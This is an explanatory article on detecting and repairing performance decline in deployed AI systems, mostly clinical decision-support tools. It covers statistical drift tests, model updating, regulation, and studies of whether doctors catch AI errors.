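The chart's usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, or about 35.5% and 58.5% here. A month would fall outside them by chance only about once in 30 years. If prevalence fell to 2%, only 14% of alerts would be correct, and the chart would almost certainly show the drop in the first month.

The same chart is slow to reveal a small decline. If the share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 42%, only about one month in 23 would drop below the lower limit, so staff would wait almost two years on average for a signal. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. With a_t as the percentage of correct alerts in month t, the running total is:

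S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 47 − a_t − 2.5)

The 2.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. A month at 42% adds 2.5 points to the total, and a month at 47% subtracts 2.5. If staff investigate when the total reaches 15, they will notice the five-point decline after about seven months on average, and false alarms will be very rare.

A chart can't correct for misleading results. When early treatment saves a patient, the alert will still count as a false alarm. The share of alerts that are correct also doesn't measure how many patients the alert missed, so the hospital has to check some patients who never triggered it.

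### Comparing the inputs

Inputs are harder to chart because there are so many of them. If 91 measurements were independent and each had its own chart, at least one chart would give a false alarm in about one month in five. The charts could also all look normal while an unusual combination of measurements became common.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patients instead. It needs a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones. The squared discrepancy between an old group of patients and a new one is:

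MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If the groups come from the same distribution, patients are as similar across groups as within them, and MMD² is about 0. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the old group, 0.62 within the new one and 0.55 between them. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

To find out whether 0.12 is large, the software randomly splits all the patients into two groups and recalculates MMD², repeating both steps perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than ten of the random splits give a value of 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original difference.

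Some changes in inputs are easy to miss unless an institution compares new inputs with earlier ones. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system that began to recall three times as many women for further tests after a software update changed the scanner's images. The model itself had not changed. A monitor that compared images from before and after the update could have flagged the change before anyone knew which recalls were unnecessary.

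But with enough patients, the test will give a very small p-value even for a difference too small to affect anybody's care. It also doesn't show which measurement changed, and no comparison of inputs can detect a pure concept shift.

### Estimating prevalence from the outputs

Outputs are simpler to compare because the model has already reduced each patient to a score or an alert. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that flags 0.1% of patients for pneumonia in autumn and 5% in January. Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses such a change to estimate how common the disease has become, without new diagnoses or knowledge of how the model works.

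The method assumes label shift. Patients with sepsis then look the same as before, so the alert still flags 80% of them, and it still flags 10% of patients without sepsis. With π as the new prevalence, the share of patients flagged is:

r = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π

Solving for prevalence gives π = (r − 0.10)/0.70. If the alert now flags 11.4% of patients, prevalence is (0.114 − 0.10)/0.70 = 2%.

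With more than two possible answers, the same reasoning gives one equation for each output. Lipton and colleagues write these equations as μ = Cw, where μ lists how often the model now gives each output, and C is a table, made from old labelled cases, of how often each output occurred together with each true answer. Solving for w gives the ratio of each answer's new frequency to its old one. For the sepsis alert, the prevalence correction uses these ratios, which are 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 for sepsis and 0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09 for no sepsis.

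The model's outputs must depend on the answer, but they don't have to be accurate or well calibrated. If the alert flagged patients with and without sepsis equally often, the 0.70 would become 0 and there would be no solution. Weak models also give imprecise estimates, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. Even with this fairly good alert, 1,000 patients would give a 95% range from zero to almost 5%. With 10,000 patients, the range would be about 1.1% to 2.9%. Small errors in the old figures also matter, since the estimate would be 3.4% instead of 2% if the specificity was really 91%.

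Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under label shift, the frequencies of the answers have changed if and only if the frequencies of the outputs have. A hospital can therefore test for label shift by comparing outputs alone. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, this test was better at detecting shifts than comparing the images themselves, and almost as good as comparing the true answers.

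The estimate can be badly wrong if the shift is of a different kind. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but the laboratory replaces a blood test with one that gives lower readings. The alert now detects only 60% of sepsis cases and its specificity rises to 94%, so it again flags 11.4% of patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis is rarer | Blood test has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 100 |
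| Correct alerts | 16 | 60 |
| False alerts | 98 | 54 |
| All alerts | 114 | 114 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 4 | 40 |
| Estimated prevalence | 2% | 2% |

In the second case, the hospital would conclude that sepsis had become rare when the alert was actually missing twice as many cases as before. The prevalence correction would then make things worse by lowering every patient's stated risk. A stated risk of 50%, for example, would fall to 16%.

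If the alert flagged only 8% of a large number of patients, the formula would give an impossible prevalence of −3%, so the assumption of label shift would have to be false. An estimate of 2% looks reasonable, so it wouldn't expose a false assumption. The hospital can check that estimate by confirming the diagnosis in a random sample of 200 patients. It should find about four with sepsis if the estimate is right and about 20 if prevalence hasn't changed.

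### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of monitoring a model without outcome data, reported in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*. They used records from 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

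The researchers first tried several detectors on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the records. The best one applied MMD to the model's outputs. They used the outputs only to summarize each patient, not to estimate prevalence, so the method could also detect shifts other than label shift.

The detector found differences between academic and community hospitals, between age groups, and between patients from nursing homes and others. It also detected changes in how often doctors at one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). It did not flag an upgrade to a more sensitive test for heart damage at two other hospitals. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Monitoring only long periods could therefore miss a short crisis.

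Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to see which shifts were harmful. A model trained at community hospitals had an AUROC 0.05 lower for patients aged 65 or over at academic hospitals. After the changes in blood testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. With so many groups of patients, a few large falls could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a hospital should check separate groups as well as the average. Although the detector found the shifts without outcome data, the researchers needed that data to tell which shifts were harmful.

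The team simulated several ways of updating the model between March 2019 and August 2020. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were a 120-day update interval and the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Training on all recent patients worked better than training only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly or those it had flagged.

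The paper reports that updating the model during the pandemic raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet on the 2019–2020 test data, it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in every disease group the paper gives a figure for. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen settings using the same months they evaluated on, which would exaggerate the benefit. The study is decent evidence that updating a model after a shift helps, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

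### Choosing a repair

Before repairing a model, an institution should look for the cause of the decline, because the fault may not be in the model. If a data feed has stopped sending blood results, for example, the hospital should fix the feed, because retraining would only adapt the model to the missing results. Rotalinti and colleagues report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The group suggests checking first whether performance has declined, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether staff now define or record the outcome differently.

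The group also recommends setting two limits in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic system may justify switching it off during the investigation, while a slow, small one can wait for routine maintenance. The right limits depend on how the system is used. Some extra false alarms may be acceptable in a screening programme, but a small rise in missed cases could be serious in an emergency department.

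If the model does need repair, the options differ in how much they change.

| Repair | What it changes | What it can fix | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score that triggers an alert | Too many or too few alerts | Ranking and stated risks stay the same |
| Recalibration | The risk attached to each score | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Ranking stays the same |
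| Reweighting | How much each old case counts in training | A new mix of familiar cases | Can't supply missing kinds of case or changed answers |
| Retraining | The whole model | Changed answers and new kinds of case | Needs enough new cases with known answers |
| Continual learning | The model, through repeated small updates | Gradual change | May forget older kinds of case |
| Updated sources | The documents that retrieval supplies | Changed facts and rules | The model may still misread them |

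Setting a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software fixed the breast-screening system. Changing the threshold works if the model still ranks patients well and its scores have only shifted up or down.

Recalibration changes the stated risks too. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The number a raises or lowers every risk, and b spreads the risks out or pulls them together. For the sepsis tool whose calibration slope fell to an average of 0.69, b would be 0.69. If a is 0, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 82%, and one of 10% becomes 18%. The prevalence correction is the special case that changes a and keeps b at 1. Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer recent outcomes than retraining.

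Recalibration is often enough to repair a decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, which kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted risks became less accurate. But recalibration can't correct a wrong ranking. If a new treatment makes one group of high-risk patients safer, the model has to be retrained to rank them lower.

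Reweighting is a way to retrain on old data. In the sepsis example, each old patient with sepsis would count as 0.2 of a patient and each of the others as 1.09. This is useful when new outcomes are scarce, but no weight can make up for a disease that is missing from the old records. Reweighting old essays also won't help if an examination board stops giving marks for spelling, because the old marks all include spelling.

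For a language model that uses retrieval, the easiest repair is to update the documents it retrieves. When a legislature amends a tenancy rule, a research service can add the new text the same day and filter by date, without changing the model. Someone still has to check the answers, since even the best model in the guideline experiment made clinical errors when given the new text.

### Updating without forgetting

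Retraining a model on recent cases can make it worse on older kinds of case, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same internal numbers for all its cases, and training it only on one month's patients changes those numbers in whatever way reduces that month's errors. July's data may include no flu patients, so training on it can damage what the network had learned about flu, and the hospital would discover the damage only in winter, when flu patients return.

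The Toronto study found signs of the same problem. Longer training during an update led to forgetting and overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of the recent cases. As the researchers adjusted a model with more data from community hospitals, it performed steadily worse at the academic ones.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* lists several remedies. Developers can mix old cases into each update (rehearsal), penalise large changes to the model's internal numbers, or freeze part of the network. Rehearsal is the easiest to understand, but it conflicts with the purpose of the update if the right answers have changed. For example, an essay scorer that rehearses essays marked under an old scheme will keep relearning that scheme. Developers have to decide which old cases still have the right answers, and re-mark or drop the rest.

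An institution can guard against forgetting by testing each new version on both recent cases and a saved set of older and rarer kinds. It should also be able to go back to the previous version. Forgetting matters less for the Texas essay scorer, which marks only one set of tasks at a time, than for a hospital's model, which has to handle July and January patients with the same parameters.

### When the supplier changes the model

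Hospitals and law firms often use language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model, or change its instructions, safety filters or search tools, without renaming the product. Earlier test results may then no longer apply. This is not distribution shift, since the cases and the correct answers may be unchanged.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* cites an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 a radiology exam and repeated it several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from the supplier's changes to the model, because language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day. A wider evaluation found that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions. The review suggests that a supplier's effort to improve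 one ability may weaken another.

A model that is better overall can still be worse at a particular task, as GPT-6 Astra was at legal research. A law firm that had tested the previous model would have reason to object to an automatic upgrade.

An institution can keep a private set of test questions with agreed answers and put them to the model at regular intervals. Suppose a hospital has 200 such questions. It asks them twice on the same day and 16 answers differ, which gives a measure of the model's ordinary variation. A month later, 40 answers differ from the first set. Chance would usually produce about 8 to 24 differences, so something has probably changed. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, the new version is probably worse at this hospital's questions, since chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time.

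If a supplier offers dated versions of a model, the institution can also stay on one until it has tested the next. If it runs an open model on its own machines, it fully controls when the model changes. The model's knowledge still becomes outdated either way, so the institution has to keep the documents the model retrieves current and plan its own upgrades.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators used to approve a medical device as a fixed product, which made it hard to repair a model whose performance declined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the plan describes the intended changes to the model, how the maker will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new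 application for each one. A plan can cover yearly recalibration, for instance, but it may not cover the repair needed after an unexpected disease appears, because the maker has to anticipate each change.

The FDA's demands for monitoring are less firm. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that says makers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

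In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models, and again asked about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). So in late 2026 the FDA was still deciding what to require for real-world performance. Any requirements will apply only to medical devices, not to legal research services or essay scorers.

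The European Union's AI Act covers more professions and requires makers of "high-risk" systems to follow a written plan for monitoring them after sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring among the high-risk uses. The Act also covers AI in many medical devices, where its rules add to existing device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

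The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements, partly because technical standards were late:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for listed high-risk uses, including exam scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
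| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The monitoring duty may already apply formally. The postponement covers only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their main requirements, and the monitoring duty is in another part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. An authority probably could not enforce it before the definition of a high-risk system applies, and Taylor Wessing treats August 2028 as the date to prepare for.

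Apart from systems for public authorities, those already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design. A maker might therefore leave an ageing model unrepaired to avoid the new requirements. This risk will depend largely on whether authorities count retraining as a significant design change.

Both the American and the European rules put most of the responsibility on the maker. Rotalinti and colleagues note that regulators usually check that makers monitor their systems continuously, rather than doing it themselves. But a maker may not see the results at each hospital, and the four health systems that used Epic's second sepsis model needed very different alert levels. Some monitoring therefore has to happen where people use the system.

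### How many institutions monitor their systems?

No dependable figure exists for how many institutions can detect and repair a decline. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, counts more than 1,600 FDA-authorised AI devices and writes that regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use. The FDA has contracted with ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system.

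Indirect evidence suggests that careful monitoring is not yet routine. Dolin and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring should be standard for digital health tools. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* notes that researchers have paid far less attention to monitoring than to making models work for new populations. Many healthcare organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan results, although some may have checked it locally and found it worked well enough.

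Schools have no better count. Texas and Massachusetts monitor essay marking by having a sample of essays marked a second time, though in Massachusetts this check missed the faulty marks of 2025.

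## Do human experts catch the system's errors?

An institution can tolerate some wrong advice from a decision-support system if the professional using it notices when the advice doesn't fit the case. Laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also assume that people will catch errors. But a reviewer also has to leave correct advice alone. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the 900 correct answers removes 50 errors and adds 45.

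Most research has looked at the danger of relying on the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

### A wrong label and sixty patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would stop believing a system after watching it fail. They ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one an unproven drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as more likely to respond to the drug and half as less likely.

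The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

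| Experiment | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More likely to respond | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | Less likely to respond | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | More likely to respond | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| 2 | Less likely to respond | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look true. They gave the drug to more of the "more likely" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. They left only about three "more likely" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug.

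The second experiment is more worrying. About 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did, and the average physician saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate. A simple tally would have shown that neither the labels nor the drug made a difference to recovery.

The task was much simpler than medicine. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests, so it was reasonable to trust it at first. The study also had no comparison group that received labels from another source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, in experiments that did not attribute the labels to AI, so people may simply trust labels. Either way, a doctor facing a truly novel case also has little prior knowledge to weigh against the advice.

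### When does experience protect?

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

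More encouragingly, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when AI gave wrong advice with a fluent explanation. Such advice lowered accuracy by about 21% among people who weren't doctors, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

These results are easier to reconcile if experience helps experts catch errors mainly by giving them independent knowledge of the case. An experienced family doctor can compare an explanation with many similar patients, but nobody had any experience of the invented disease. If this is right, human review is weakest for novel cases, where it is most needed. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none compared familiar and unfamiliar cases within the same task.

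Controlled experiments on practising lawyers and teachers are much rarer. The closest legal evidence is a randomised experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), which Vinas and colleagues cite. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. The system's errors made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw its output before forming a view. But the participants were not lawyers, who would know more about evidence and have more to lose.

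Court records can't show how often lawyers catch the system's errors. The tracker of AI hallucinations in court matters omits false citations that lawyers caught before filing, and some of the people who filed false citations had no lawyer. In education, the teacher in Lowell noticed faulty essay marks that routine checks had missed, but one case doesn't show how often professionals catch such errors.

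### Two trials with real patients

In a working clinic, staff have other patients waiting and can ignore the software. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during each visit. AI Consult shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice, and red if the officer should review the decision (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025).

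Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little or not at all. It did improve the officers' notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

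An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these responses were to good advice, since only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or bad. The more common mistake in these clinics was therefore underusing the system.

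Override rates are hard to interpret alone. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found rates between 12% and 38% in four studies of prediction tools, but a rate of 30% could mean that experts carefully reviewed a poor tool's output or that they dismissed a good tool's output without proper review.

The trial provides almost no evidence about unusual patients. Suppose 1% of the patients in each group, or about 47 people, were unusual, and the tool cut their risk of treatment failure from 20% to 10%. That would prevent about five failures, while chance alone could easily change a total of around 100 by ten. If the tool instead doubled their risk, the effect would be nearly as hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, which probably removed some of the most unusual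 cases. They say the trial was too small to detect rare harms and cite a calculation that measuring modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

A single case can still show what is possible. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. The clinical officer, Njeri, credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

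The second trial took place in an emergency department and tested Shaked, a system built on several language models. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Rambam hospital in Haifa uses the system, and that its developers say it identifies complex or unusual cases within seconds. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) reports that the trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

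Doctors' use of Shaked fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 10% after eight hours. Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness during shifts, but that doesn't explain why use was lower in the fourth week than in the first, unless doctors were also working longer shifts by then. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have decided that they learned little from the system.

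Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, which leaves only one error that a doctor could have caught. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, and it could be higher for unusual patients. The odds of doctors using the system were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology. If they also turn to it for puzzling patients, they will rely on it most where there is the least evidence about its accuracy.

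### Learning to defer

Instead of asking a person to review every case equally, a hospital can divide the cases between the person and the system. In learning to defer, developers train the system to hand over the cases in which the person is expected to do better. With x as the description of a case, the rule is to defer if

P(person is right | x) − c > P(system is right | x)

where c is the cost of the person's time, expressed as a loss of accuracy. Ordinary abstention considers only the right-hand side, while learning to defer also considers whether the person would do any better.

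Suppose a hospital has 100 patients of three kinds and ignores the cost of time.

| Kind of patient | Number | System right | Doctor right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 95% | 90% | System |
| Recent surgery | 15 | 70% | 90% | Doctor |
| Very rare disease | 5 | 60% | 40% | System |

On average, the system alone gets 89.5 patients right, the doctor alone gets 87.5, and the division of work between them gets 92.5. A rule that sent the doctor every case in which the system was less than 80% sure would get 91.5, because the doctor would also receive the rare diseases and do worse on them than the system.

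Both probabilities come from past cases, so the rule becomes less reliable when the cases change. Suppose 20 of the 80 patients who look ordinary are now taking the new cancer drug that mimics sepsis. The system is right for 30% of them and the doctor for 80%. The earlier evidence on confidence scores suggests that the system's scores may be as high for these patients as for the others, in which case it would keep them instead of passing them to the doctor. The rule, which improved results before the change, would then get 79.5 patients right, compared with 85.5 for the doctor alone.

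The estimate for the doctor can also become outdated. It may come from well-rested specialists, while a tired junior doctor takes the cases at night. Once the rule is in use, the hospital stops seeing the doctor's unaided decisions on the cases the system keeps, so it can't tell whether the doctor has become better at them than the system. It can find out by sending a small random share of those cases to a doctor who doesn't see the system's answer. This also provides an independent check on the system, like the random sample of human-marked essays in Texas.

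### Who gets the blame?

A doctor may notice a doubtful recommendation and still follow it for fear of a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI system had missed it too. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

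The jurors' view is partly reasonable, since ignoring a correct warning seems worse than never receiving one. But they saw only cases where the doctor was wrong and the patient suffered. A doctor who rightly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, so juries hardly ever see the benefit of overruling a system. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when the researchers told them how often the AI system was wrong.

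The legal pressure on a doctor depends on what the system recommends. If it flags an abnormality, ordering another scan is legally safest, even if the doctor thinks the flag is wrong. This adds cost and worry but may occasionally catch something. The incentive is worse if the system finds nothing in an unusual patient. A doctor who agrees and turns out to be wrong can expect a more forgiving jury than one who overruled a warning, and so has less reason to keep looking.

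These are simulated verdicts, and real ones are scarce. In October 2025 an executive at a malpractice insurer told Medical Economics (2025) that AI had not been central to any documented US malpractice case. US law generally holds the physician responsible for negligence even when AI is involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports an Alabama case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Relying on doctors to catch errors can therefore also protect the maker of a faulty tool.

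In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It wants developers, and hospitals that require staff to use a product, to be responsible instead. That would reduce the pressure on physicians to agree with a system, but it could also weaken their incentive to check it if using it "as intended" doesn't include checking.

### Can professionals stay good enough to disagree?

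A reviewer who rarely works without a system may lose the skill to notice its errors. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in about 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

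Loss of skill isn't inevitable. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer with AI input during training, practice, or both. As the title indicates, AI can help novices learn while keeping their mistakes different from one another's. Those differences matter for review because they give a second reader a chance of catching what the first one missed.

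Shahar Shelly, who developed Shaked, has warned that doctors' ability to think without help may weaken. He suggests leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete, according to *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026). *First Interpret Alone, Then Turn to AI* (Hadar, 2026) reports advice that doctors read a test themselves before consulting the software, and concern about trainees' skills.

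### What helps people notice errors?

Having professionals judge a case alone before they see the system's advice fits the experiment on guilty verdicts, in which wrong support did less damage when it came after the participant's own judgement. This order also leaves a record of what the professional thought, so an institution can see how often the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. But a first opinion can be hard to give up. The Kenyan tool also gave feedback on what the officers had already written, and they often failed to act fully on good advice. A hospital therefore needs a further step for disagreements, such as a second doctor who sees both opinions without knowing which one came from the system.

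Reading a scan before seeing the AI result may also protect doctors in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI result, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the study measures blame and doesn't show whether the extra reading improves accuracy.

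Warnings take less effort to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased system. Its errors influenced people less when they were warned that it could be wrong. But a general warning doesn't show which cases need attention, and people may stop noticing it after the system has given a few hundred correct answers.

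A more specific approach is to display how confident the system is in each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a randomised trial planned for 50 participants. It shows physicians a language model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. These signals could draw doctors' attention to doubtful answers. But if the system is confidently wrong about a novel case, a green signal would make the doctor less likely to object.

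An institution can also test its reviewers. Airports do this by occasionally inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. A hospital can plant wrong advice in old cases with known outcomes, including some unlike anything in the system's training data, but it shouldn't do this in the care of real patients. If doctors caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 45% and 74%. The test would also need plenty of cases with correct advice, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.
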